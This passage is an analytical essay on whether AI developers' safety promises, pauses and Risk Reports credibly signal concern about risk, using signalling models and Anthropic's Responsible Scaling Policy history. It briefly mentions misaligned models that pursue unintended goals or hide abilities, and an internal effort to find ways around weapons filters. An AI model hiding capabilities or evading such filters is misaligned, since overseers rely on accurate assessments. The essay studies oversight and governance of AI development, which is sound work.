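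The harm at stake may grow too. If the worried developer now values the harm averted at 150, it will pause despite the higher cost. But the penalty for revising may shrink. States punish one another through repeated dealings, and Patell and Guest point out that a state with overwhelming power might no longer need those dealings. A developer far ahead of its competitors might likewise depend less on the goodwill of customers or recruits. If both types of developer foresee that this penalty will fall from 15 to 3 by the time the pause is due, both will sign. One remedy Patell and Guest suggest for states is a deposit that grows over time. A developer could do something similar by depositing its own shares, which would gain value as its prospects improved.

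The type shift problem is that the sender may change between making a promise and having to keep it. In Patell and Guest's model, the restrained state has some probability of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 50 from being dominated, it holds back only while that probability is 20% or less. Above 20%, it attacks even after a signal that would have reassured it if types were fixed.

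A developer's beliefs can change after it signs a promise, because its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. Suppose a signature once proved that a developer was worried, but each year 15% of worried developers become unworried and none change back. After three years, the chance that a developer that signed is still worried is about 61%. Some of this change may be reasonable, because a developer should worry less if tests show its models are safer than it feared. An old promise is therefore mainly evidence of what the company's leaders believed when they made it. Patell and Guest suggest that states keep talking to their rivals so that the reassurance stays current, and recurring costs may do the same for a developer. A developer that still pays for inconvenient safety work has given more recent evidence than one that signed a pledge three years ago.

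### Would anyone believe a lone pause?

If promises are weak evidence, an actual pause might be stronger, because the developer has already begun to give something up. After Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and before it paused general releases later that year, people disagreed about what a pause would achieve. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI wrote that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and that it could have prompted collective action. They expected a much weaker reaction if the company reported that the risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway. They also thought, even before Anthropic dropped the pledge, that it was unlikely to pause.

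Karnofsky accepted that a pause could be a credible sign of seriousness, but expected it to backfire in the political climate of early 2026. He thought it would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, spur rivals on, and probably make it easier for them to raise money and recruit. He also argued that an offer to stop a race is most credible from the competitor in the lead, so a company that drops back becomes less persuasive. He did not rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, but he objected to promising one in advance, particularly one that would begin when a developer first came to believe its systems were dangerous. He thought the developer was unlikely to be able to convince anyone else at that point.

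The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a pause reveals. An observer who calls a company deluded for pausing accepts that the company believes in the danger and doubts only that the belief is correct. Karnofsky mostly addresses whether a pause would change what governments and rivals do. A pause could fail to change that and still be evidence of what the developer believes.

Experiments on threats between states suggest that a costly signal can change what people believe without changing what they do. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly assigned some players in a deterrence game a high resolve to fight. These players were more likely to pay a sunk cost to show it, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not back down, contrary to the senders' expectations. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*,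 surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands influenced their judgements of a country's resolve, as they did the public's. The results may differ because survey respondents only had to judge resolve, while players had to act on their judgement.

The size of the cost also affects whether people believe a signal. In Quek's later experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each read about one of the four kinds of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The average ratings, from 0 to 6, were:

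| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, except when the sender could recover the cost by following through. These results are consistent with Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. A brief or partial pause might therefore persuade few people. But participants were told exactly how costly each signal was, whereas outsiders can only guess what a pause costs a developer. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026, it still gave selected technology partners access, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, so an outsider would have had to estimate how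 much business it was giving up.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, also considers how easily a sender can fake a signal. A developer could announce a pause and continue the same work internally, or present an ordinary delay as caution. Checks on its training runs would help detect the continued work, but detecting a misrepresented delay would require knowing when the company had planned to release the model.

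Rosenstock also warns that a signal expensive enough to be believed may be incompatible with staying competitive. Karnofsky's point about rivals does affect the inference here. Suppose rivals fill most of the gap when a developer pauses, so the pause averts only a fifth as much harm. Its value falls from 30 to 6 for the worried developer and from 2 to 0.4 for the unworried one. Even if the promise must be kept, the worried developer now signs only if the pause costs less than 18. If the pause costs 20, both developers refuse, although the worried one is as afraid of the technology as before.

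## The view that keeping room to revise reveals uncertainty and competition, not low concern

A developer that is worried about risk may still refuse to promise a pause, either because most of the benefit would be lost if rivals kept going or because it can't tell in advance when a pause would be the right response. On this view, outsiders learn little about a developer's private beliefs about risk when it declines to bind itself or loosens an old promise. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the policy's history provides detailed evidence for judging them.

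### How the promise to pause changed

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one below. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it was hard to specify protections for models several generations away. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and the matching protections were not ready.

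Even this version had an escape clause. According to GovAI, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. METR had suggested a different clause for policies of this type, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It would let a developer carry on if it thought the danger from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. It therefore could not have used the clause without admitting that it believed the risk was high.

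Anthropic widened its own clause in version 2.0, in October 2024. The new clause let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was on course to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. The clause was in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still stated the safety commitment without conditions, so only someone who read the footnote would have seen that a careless rival could release Anthropic from it. Habryka said that the employees he spoke to had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

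The 2024 and 2025 versions also gave Anthropic more room for judgement in smaller ways. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. The threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help became a checkpoint, which led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger protections. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached it. Two months later, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also tightened the policy in places, adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research or helps state weapons programmes.

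Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It moved its most demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, into its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks.

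Anthropic kept the protections already in place, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. It also kept a channel for staff to report violations, the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a promise not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

The main additions were two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its public models, and from internal models that add significant risk, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated safety goals that Anthropic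 does not treat as hard commitments but promises to grade in public.

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they apply only in particular competitive situations. The table compares them with version 2.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One is about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections | May lower its own protections | Follows its own plans, with no promise to delay |
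| All those with comparable models have strong protections | Keeps the required protections or pauses | Matches them, and delays until it can |
| None will soon have a comparable model | Keeps the required protections or pauses | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Too little to tell | Keeps the required protections or pauses | Follows its own plans, with no promise to delay |

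The old and new versions are most alike when a rival is clearly careless, because Anthropic could have escaped its old promise in that case too. They differ most when Anthropic knows too little to tell whether a rival is careless. This may be the usual situation, since Karnofsky concedes that a company struggles to find out how well its competitors protect their models, especially models they use only internally. He describes the new promises about competitors as an attempt to signal intentions, and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are small.

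### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The first revision made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought best. The second gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In the July revision, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no promise required it. These changes added oversight or stated an intention, but none restored the old promise.

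The most consequential edits concerned the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that every other danger could arrive sooner. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities were improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, in a way that could lead to still greater acceleration.

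In July, Anthropic ruled out one way of meeting the second condition. The threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company argued that it wanted to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady trend might continue as it was. That is a reasonable purpose for the threshold, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and outsiders have only the company's explanation from which to judge which consideration mattered more.

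The July version also narrowed the group of employees who can see completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Staff who can compare the private and public versions are a check on what the company leaves out. A smaller group weakens that check, although it would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet.

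### The company's reasons

One of the three main reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave for dropping the promise to pause is that nobody yet knows how to write a good rule. Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances that would justify a company pausing alone, but he has very low confidence that he could turn them into a rule, because so much depends on the political situation and on who would find the evidence of danger convincing. A rigid promise is meant to make it harder to do the wrong thing later, but if it rests on bad predictions, it makes it harder to do the right thing.

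Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but those results do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". When it wrote its original policy, it expected a recognisable line at which a company would strengthen its protections and use its evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one.

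A second reason is that some of the protections were out of reach. Readers generally understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed hackers once models reached the higher thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights and described the highest as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

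The third reason is competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not slow down even if they trusted everyone else to do so. He therefore rejects the common comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint but each fears that the other will cheat.

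A developer could have any of these reasons without thinking the danger is low. Karnofsky said he thought catastrophic risk from the systems of the time was not high, but that this did not prompt the change. He thought the old policy was already distorting Anthropic's safety work and risk assessments every day, and that the harm could grow a lot as models improved.

He also considered a company unlike his own. If a company made the promise only to look good, he wrote, it would probably have little effect, and the company would abandon it once it clearly became a constraint. At a company that cared, the promise would distort planning, so the company should drop it. By his account, both types of developer end up without the promise, so an outsider who sees a developer drop it cannot tell which type that developer is.

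The timing of Anthropic's revision is still weak evidence of good faith. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last possible moment would send a much worse message than revising early on principle. Anthropic acted before any finding had forced it to pause, and it wrote that the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen. An opportunistic company would be more likely to wait, since it could keep gaining credibility from its original commitments. But an opportunistic company that foresaw trouble might also revise early.

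### When a worried developer keeps its options open

The earlier model assumed that a promised pause would certainly avert some harm. Suppose instead that the developer promises to pause if a test gives a particular result, and nobody knows yet whether pausing then would help. The test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or the danger may lie elsewhere. Let p be the probability that a pause would help.

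The other numbers are the same as before. Signing brings a credibility reward of 12, and pausing brings a loss of 20. If the pause helps, a worried developer values the harm averted at 30 and an unworried one at 2. If it doesn't help, neither gains anything from it. Both types expect the test to give this result at some point, and by then they will know whether a pause would help.

A worried developer that signs a strict promise pauses in every case, which is worth 12 + 30p − 20. If it stays free to revise, it pauses only when that would help, which is worth (30 − 20) × p, or 10p. Signing is better only if p is above 40%. At 30%, the worried developer gets 1 by signing and 3 by staying free, so it refuses. The unworried developer also refuses, because it would lose more than 7 by signing. An outsider who took refusal as a sign of low concern would be wrong about the worried developer.

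An escape clause seems to solve the problem if the promise lapses whenever a pause would not help and outsiders can check whether it would. The worried developer then gets 12 + 10p by signing and always signs. The unworried one has to pause only when pausing would help, so it gets 12 − 18p and signs whenever p is below 67%.

| Chance that a pause would help | Strict promise | Promise with an escape clause that outsiders can check |
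|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Both refuse | Both sign |
| 40% to 67% | Only the worried developer signs | Both sign |
| Above 67% | Only the worried developer signs | Only the worried developer signs |

When p is low, worried and unworried developers make the same choice, with or without the escape clause. They all reject the strict promise because it is too rigid, and they all accept the flexible one because it rarely binds. In the middle range, the clause removes information about the developer's concern that the strict promise would have provided. If the developer decides when the clause applies, an unworried developer can always invoke it, and so will sign whatever the value of p.

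This supports part of the third view. When nobody can write a trigger that is likely to fire at the right time, outsiders can't infer a developer's beliefs about risk from its refusal to make a strict promise. But this argument applies only to promises whose value depends on the future in this way. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. Such promises would be a small burden and would remain sensible whatever rivals do. Uncertainty and competition are poor reasons to refuse them, so outsiders can learn more from that refusal than from a refusal to promise a pause.

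Under the model, Anthropic's pause promise should also have counted as weaker evidence of its beliefs from October 2024, more than a year before the change that drew the public's attention. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, so the promise was close to the strict kind. From October 2024, a single careless competitor was enough to release the company, and Anthropic would judge whether the competitor's protections were equivalent.

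If rivals are the only reason a company refuses to bind itself, it should want rules that bind every company. GovAI thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote such rules than its own argument implied. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would limit the speed of development, though he maintained that a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable. This is what the competitive explanation predicts, but it is still only a proposal, and a leading company may also favour rules that smaller competitors would find hard to meet.

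### How a binding rule can distort reports

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky worried about candour because he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that protections were on track, but he does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions.

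The pressure matters most when the evidence leaves room for judgement, as it did by early 2026. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Such assessments can lean towards the convenient answer without anyone lying. For example, a team might ask for one more test before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, but not before ruling it out.

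Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 models come up for assessment and 200 of them are actually over the line. If a declaration has no consequences, developers declare 80% of the models over the line and wrongly declare 10% of the rest. If a declaration forces a pause, they declare only 30% of the models over the line and wrongly declare 1% of the rest.

| | No consequences | Binding rule |
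|---|---|---|
| Over the line and declared | 160 | 60 |
| Over the line and not declared | 40 | 140 |
| Under the line and declared | 80 | 8 |
| Under the line and not declared | 720 | 792 |
| Chance that a declared model is over the line | 67% | 88% |
| Chance that an undeclared model is over the line | 5% | 15% |

The binding rule makes declarations more believable, but it also makes the absence of one less reassuring. A developer that declares a crossing despite the expense almost certainly believes it, so a declaration is right 88% of the time (60 of 68), up from 67% (160 of 240) when declarations are free. Developers also leave many more dangerous models unflagged, so 15% of unflagged models are over the line (140 of 932), up from 5% (40 of 760).

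Most reports are reassurances, so the second effect is larger. With free declarations, knowing whether the developer has declared a crossing reduces a reader's uncertainty, measured as variance, by about 43% on average, compared with about 21% under the binding rule. These figures depend on how far honesty falls, which nobody has measured. If false alarms drop to 1%, even a little reluctance makes reassurances less reliable, because this happens as soon as developers declare fewer than 78% of true crossings.

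An escape clause does not remove the incentive to distort risk assessments. GovAI observed that a company wanting to use one would have a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even if it added a lot. The distortion would shift from claims about whether the model is dangerous to claims about how it compares with others.

Events later in 2026 provide a rough test. After February, crossing the threshold for automated research no longer obliged Anthropic to pause. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in existing models. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had published an assessment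 of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. It is easier to imagine the company declaring the crossing early, based on a forecast, under the new policy than under one that would have required it to stop.

There are other explanations. The models had improved since February. Companies also face legal penalties for misleading investors, so Anthropic had a separate reason to disclose. And investors may see accelerating research more as good news than as a warning.

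METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review published on 5 November, gives a less favourable picture of the months before. It covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was slow to declare a crossing even though doing so would not have triggered a pause. The threshold is hard to apply, and a sincere assessor could have reached either answer. Still, the case suggests that removing the heaviest consequence of a crossing does not make self-assessment reliable.

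Under version 3.0, declaring a model "highly capable" also has consequences. The company must obtain an outside review if it redacts much of the report, and it may have to delay if it is clearly in the lead. These consequences are far milder than an automatic pause, but they still give a company reason to hesitate before making that declaration.

A pause is better evidence of concern when a developer has declared that a threshold has been crossed but is not obliged to stop, because a developer bound by a rule may pause only to avoid the penalty for breaking it. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models. This decision is more informative than it would have been if a rule had required it.

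### The same freedom suits a developer that does not care

Critics reply that these arguments assume a developer that wants to report honestly. Zvi lists the commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned, and a company unworried about risk would gladly make the same change. Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports and Roadmaps but contains little to ensure their quality.

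The example changes if some developers are careless. Suppose half of the models come from careful developers, who report as before when declarations are free, catching 80% of true crossings. The other half come from careless developers, who would rather avoid attention and so declare only 20% of true crossings and 2% of false ones. An undeclared model is over the line 5% of the time if it comes from a careful developer and 17% of the time if it comes from a careless one. A reader who cannot tell the two kinds of developer apart should put the chance that an undeclared model is over the line at 12%, only slightly below the 15% under the binding rule.

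So a reader must already know something about the developer's type to interpret its reassurances, which makes it hard to learn the type from the reports. The case for flexible reporting is therefore stronger for a company that has earned trust in some other way, and a less careful competitor could adopt the same rules and benefit from being compared with it.

Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare the documents themselves. If Anthropic publishes good Risk Reports, he expects other companies to face pressure to match them, and he thinks the quality will depend mainly on whether a company employs people who take the work seriously. Quality could then distinguish between developers, because a company without such people would struggle to copy it. But outside pressure may also lead unworried companies to hire such people. Their reports would improve, which would be welcome, but a good report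 would then reveal less about what a company's leaders believe.

As GovAI put it, Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if the company itself concluded that a model was highly capable and that it had redacted a significant part of the report. The requirement therefore never applies to the models that most need checking, which are highly capable models that the company has not declared as such. Since April the Trust has had the power to request a review, which reduces this gap, and Anthropic has arranged reviews that its policy did not require.

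### What would make the reports and the Roadmap better evidence

A Risk Report would be easier to judge if it contained numbers that later events could contradict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, with arguments and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. But its main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which readers may understand differently. If Anthropic also gave a probability that each model was over each threshold, outsiders could compare those estimates with what the company and its reviewers concluded six months later. If a developer repeatedly put the chance at 5% and a third of those models turned out to be over the threshold, that would reveal either poor judgement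 or a bias.

Such a record is useful only if the thresholds stay the same. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research three times between February and July 2026. The August report includes a section on policy changes, which helps readers notice them. To rule out a convenient redefinition, the company would also have to state whether each model had crossed the threshold under the previous wording.

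Outside reviewers would need to examine the models that the developer has not declared and publish their conclusions. In the worked example, suppose a reviewer finds half of the undeclared crossings and raises no false alarms. If neither the developer nor the reviewer has flagged a model, the chance that it is over the line is then 3% with free declarations, down from 5% without review, and 8% under the binding rule, down from 15%. Review lowers the chance more under the binding rule, but 8% is still higher than the 5% for free declarations without review.

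Giving reviewers access is not enough if readers cannot see the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to reassure them, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves. Amodei reports that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have since begun work inside the company, which could extend such checking beyond individual reports.

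The Roadmap raises a different problem, because Anthropic chooses goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of them. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. It compared an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

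This goal has a good format because it includes a date, a stated level of confidence and a test against an outside benchmark, although Anthropic graded the result itself. Other goals are weaker evidence. In April, the company reported that it had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could do even if the projects achieved nothing. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, to publish a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. A company could launch the projects and publish the framework without giving up any revenue.

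By design, the goals in a Roadmap mostly reveal competence and effort. To reveal beliefs about risk, they would have to include some that an unworried developer would find too expensive, such as a fixed share of computing power for safety research or a minimum period of testing before each release. The company would also have to report which goals it abandoned because they conflicted with commercial plans. Anthropic has promised to try to avoid weakening goals merely because it cannot meet them, and to record changes in its Risk Reports, where it could also report these conflicts.

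Karnofsky's private document on when a lone pause would be justified could help too. He may be right that nobody can turn it into a rule, but Anthropic could give a dated copy to the Trust or an outside reviewer and publish it after the next major decision. The company would remain free to act as it thought best, and outsiders could see whether its reasons for the decision matched those it had written down before it knew what it would have to give up to follow them.

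## Whether a promise to stop attracts worried or unworried developers

In the earlier models, either the pause was certain or worried and unworried developers thought it equally likely. A real if-then commitment requires a pause only if its trigger condition is met. Developers disagree about how likely that is, and one that thinks it will never happen expects to give up almost nothing by promising to stop. A strict promise may therefore appeal most to the least worried developers.

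### Why expecting the trigger makes a promise expensive

Suppose a developer can make a binding promise to stop work if a trigger fires. A worried developer puts the chance of a trigger at 60%, and an unworried one puts it at 5%. Either would gain 12 in credibility by signing and lose 40 by stopping. Both would value the harm averted by stopping at 10, because by then they would be looking at the same test result, whatever they had believed before.

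If the trigger fires, stopping brings a net loss of 30. The worried developer expects to lose 60% of that, or 18, which is more than the reward, so it refuses. The unworried developer expects to lose 5% of it, or 1.5, so it signs and expects a net gain of 10.5. An outsider who took the signature as a sign of worry would misjudge both developers.

The result changes if developers care more about the harm:

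| Value of the harm averted | Expected loss, worried | Expected loss, unworried | Who signs for a reward of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 2 | Only the unworried developer |
| 10 | 18 | 1.5 | Only the unworried developer |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | The unworried developer; the worried one is indifferent |
| 30 | 6 | 0.5 | Both |
| 40 or more | 0 | 0 | Both |

Above a value of 20, both developers sign, so a signature doesn't show whether a developer is worried. At 40 or more, both would stop even without a promise, so signing requires nothing extra of them.

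In general, a developer signs if

reward > chance of the trigger × (cost of stopping − value of the harm averted)

where the bracket counts as zero if the harm averted is worth more than the cost of stopping. Only the unworried developer signs when the reward lies between its own expected loss and the larger expected loss of the worried one.

For the promise to attract only the worried developer, that developer's net loss from stopping must be enough smaller than the unworried developer's to outweigh its higher chance of having to stop. In this example, the worried developer thinks the trigger is 12 times as likely as the unworried one does, so its loss must be less than a twelfth as large. If the unworried developer still values the harm averted at 10, the worried one must value it at more than 37.5. The reward must also be below 1.5, or the unworried developer will sign too. When a pause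 is certain, both developers face the same chance of having to stop and differ only in how they value the harm, which is why the earlier model gave the more familiar result.

Making a conditional promise harder to rewrite can drive away the worried developer, whereas with a pause that was certain to fall due, it drove away the unworried one. Suppose the developer can rewrite the promise for 15 when the trigger fires. It would rather do that than lose 30 by stopping, so the worried developer's expected loss falls from 18 to 9 and it signs after all. Any revision cost below 20 has this effect.

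However, if outsiders give credit only for being worried, and realise that only unworried developers sign, they will stop rewarding signatures. Even an expected loss of 1.5 is then enough to deter developers, and nobody signs. So the reversal lasts only while outsiders misinterpret the promise or value it for some other reason. One good reason is that the promise insures against the developer's own mistakes. A government may welcome an unworried developer's binding promise to stop, because that developer is the least likely to stop voluntarily if it turns out to be wrong.

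### What a low chance of a trigger can mean

The chance that a trigger fires is the chance that the model will reach the dangerous capability multiplied by the chance that the protections will be late. The worried developer might put these at 75% and 80%, which gives 60%. The unworried one might put them at 25% and 20%, which gives 5%. But a developer that puts them at 50% and 10% also gets 5%. It takes the danger seriously but trusts its security team, so it will sign as readily as a company that thinks the capability is unlikely.

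A developer that runs its own tests can also expect to read the results generously, which makes it less likely to ever declare that the condition for stopping has been met. Willingness to sign is therefore evidence that a developer does not expect to have to stop, but the reason may be something other than a belief that the risk is low.

Karnofsky considered the broad appeal of if-then commitments an advantage. He argued in 2023 that people who disagreed with his estimates of the risk should also support such commitments, and hoped that this would produce a wide consensus on conditional pausing and then regulation. That is a sensible way to build a coalition, but a promise designed to be acceptable to people with very different beliefs will not show which of those beliefs a signatory holds.

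### Warranties

A warranty is a conditional promise that buyers already interpret as a sign of confidence. It pays out only if the product fails, so it costs a seller little if they expect few failures. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out what buyers should conclude from a warranty when they deal with the seller only once.

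Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks down. One seller's machines break down 5% of the time and another's 60%, but buyers can't tell which is which. A full warranty pays the buyer 100 after a breakdown, so a buyer with a warranty gets 100 either way and will pay up to 100 for the machine without knowing how reliable it is. If both sellers charge 100, the reliable one keeps an average of 95 per machine after paying claims, and the unreliable one keeps 40.

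Now a seller offers a machine for 50 with no warranty. The reliable seller would never do this, because it can make 95. The unreliable one would, because 50 is more than 40. The buyer can work this out and refuses, because an unreliable machine is worth only 40 on average. Both sellers therefore offer the full warranty. In Grossman's model, good and bad sellers offer the same warranty, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart, but a seller who offered less would reveal that it was a bad one. Grossman contrasts this with an earlier model by Michael Spence, in which many sellers compete, buyers differ in how much they dislike risk, and better sellers offer larger warranties.

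Applied to AI, Spence's version implies that a strict promise to stop would be a sign that the developer does not expect to have to stop, while Grossman's implies that refusing to make the promise would be a sign that it does. In both versions, the developer that promises more is the more confident one, contrary to the usual assumption that strict promises come from frightened companies.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. A full warranty compensates the buyer, who can then ignore quality, but a pause does not compensate the public for harm that has already happened. Grossman also assumes that both sides can easily see whether the product has failed, and that the chance of failure depends only on its quality. But an AI developer usually runs the test, interprets the results and decides whether its own protections are adequate.

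Even for ordinary products, a seller's refusal to offer a warranty is weaker evidence of a bad product than the model implies. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often, and pointed out that people can buy theft insurance, but usually not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm. If sellers with good products often decline to guarantee them, a developer's refusal to promise a pause is weak evidence that it expects to meet the conditions that would trigger one.

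### Terms that nobody asks for

People also leave terms out of contracts because asking for them would reveal private information. If an athlete requests extra health insurance, the team may suspect an injury and offer a lower salary. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, showed that when terms are costly to draft or enforce, leaving them out can signal the proposer's type, so contracts omit more than they would if both sides knew everything.

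Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury clause is worth 6 to an athlete who expects an injury and 0.5 to one who does not, and that negotiating it costs 2. If the team already knew who was injury-prone, that athlete would ask for the clause and gain 4. If the team doesn't know, asking reveals that the athlete expects an injury, and the team cuts its offer by 5. The injury-prone athlete would then lose 1 by asking, and the other would spend more on negotiating than the clause is worth, so neither asks and the contract has no injury clause.

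A developer faces a similar choice over how much detail to write about its highest thresholds. Precise rules for a model that can automate AI research suggest that the company expects to build one, and a nervous regulator might respond. Vague rules avoid giving that impression. When Anthropic left its highest safety levels mostly undefined in 2023, an outsider could not have told whether the levels were hard to specify or the company was reluctant to discuss such models.

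An athlete may leave a term out of a contract to avoid hinting at what they expect to happen. An AI developer has reasons to hide its expectations too, but it may also want to reveal them, since detailed rules for an extremely capable model can work as advertising. This makes a gap in a developer's framework harder to interpret than a gap in an athlete's contract.

### Who joined Responsible Care

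The best-known study of who joins a voluntary safety scheme concerns the American chemical industry. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

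In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business. They classed a company as dirty if its factories emitted more than predicted.

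In 1990, when 130 companies were in the scheme, members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also tended to pollute more than other companies in their industry, and to be in industries that polluted more. King and Lenox had expected this, because a company at risk of lawsuits and protests gains most from showing that it follows accepted practice. Membership could make careless companies look like careful ones.

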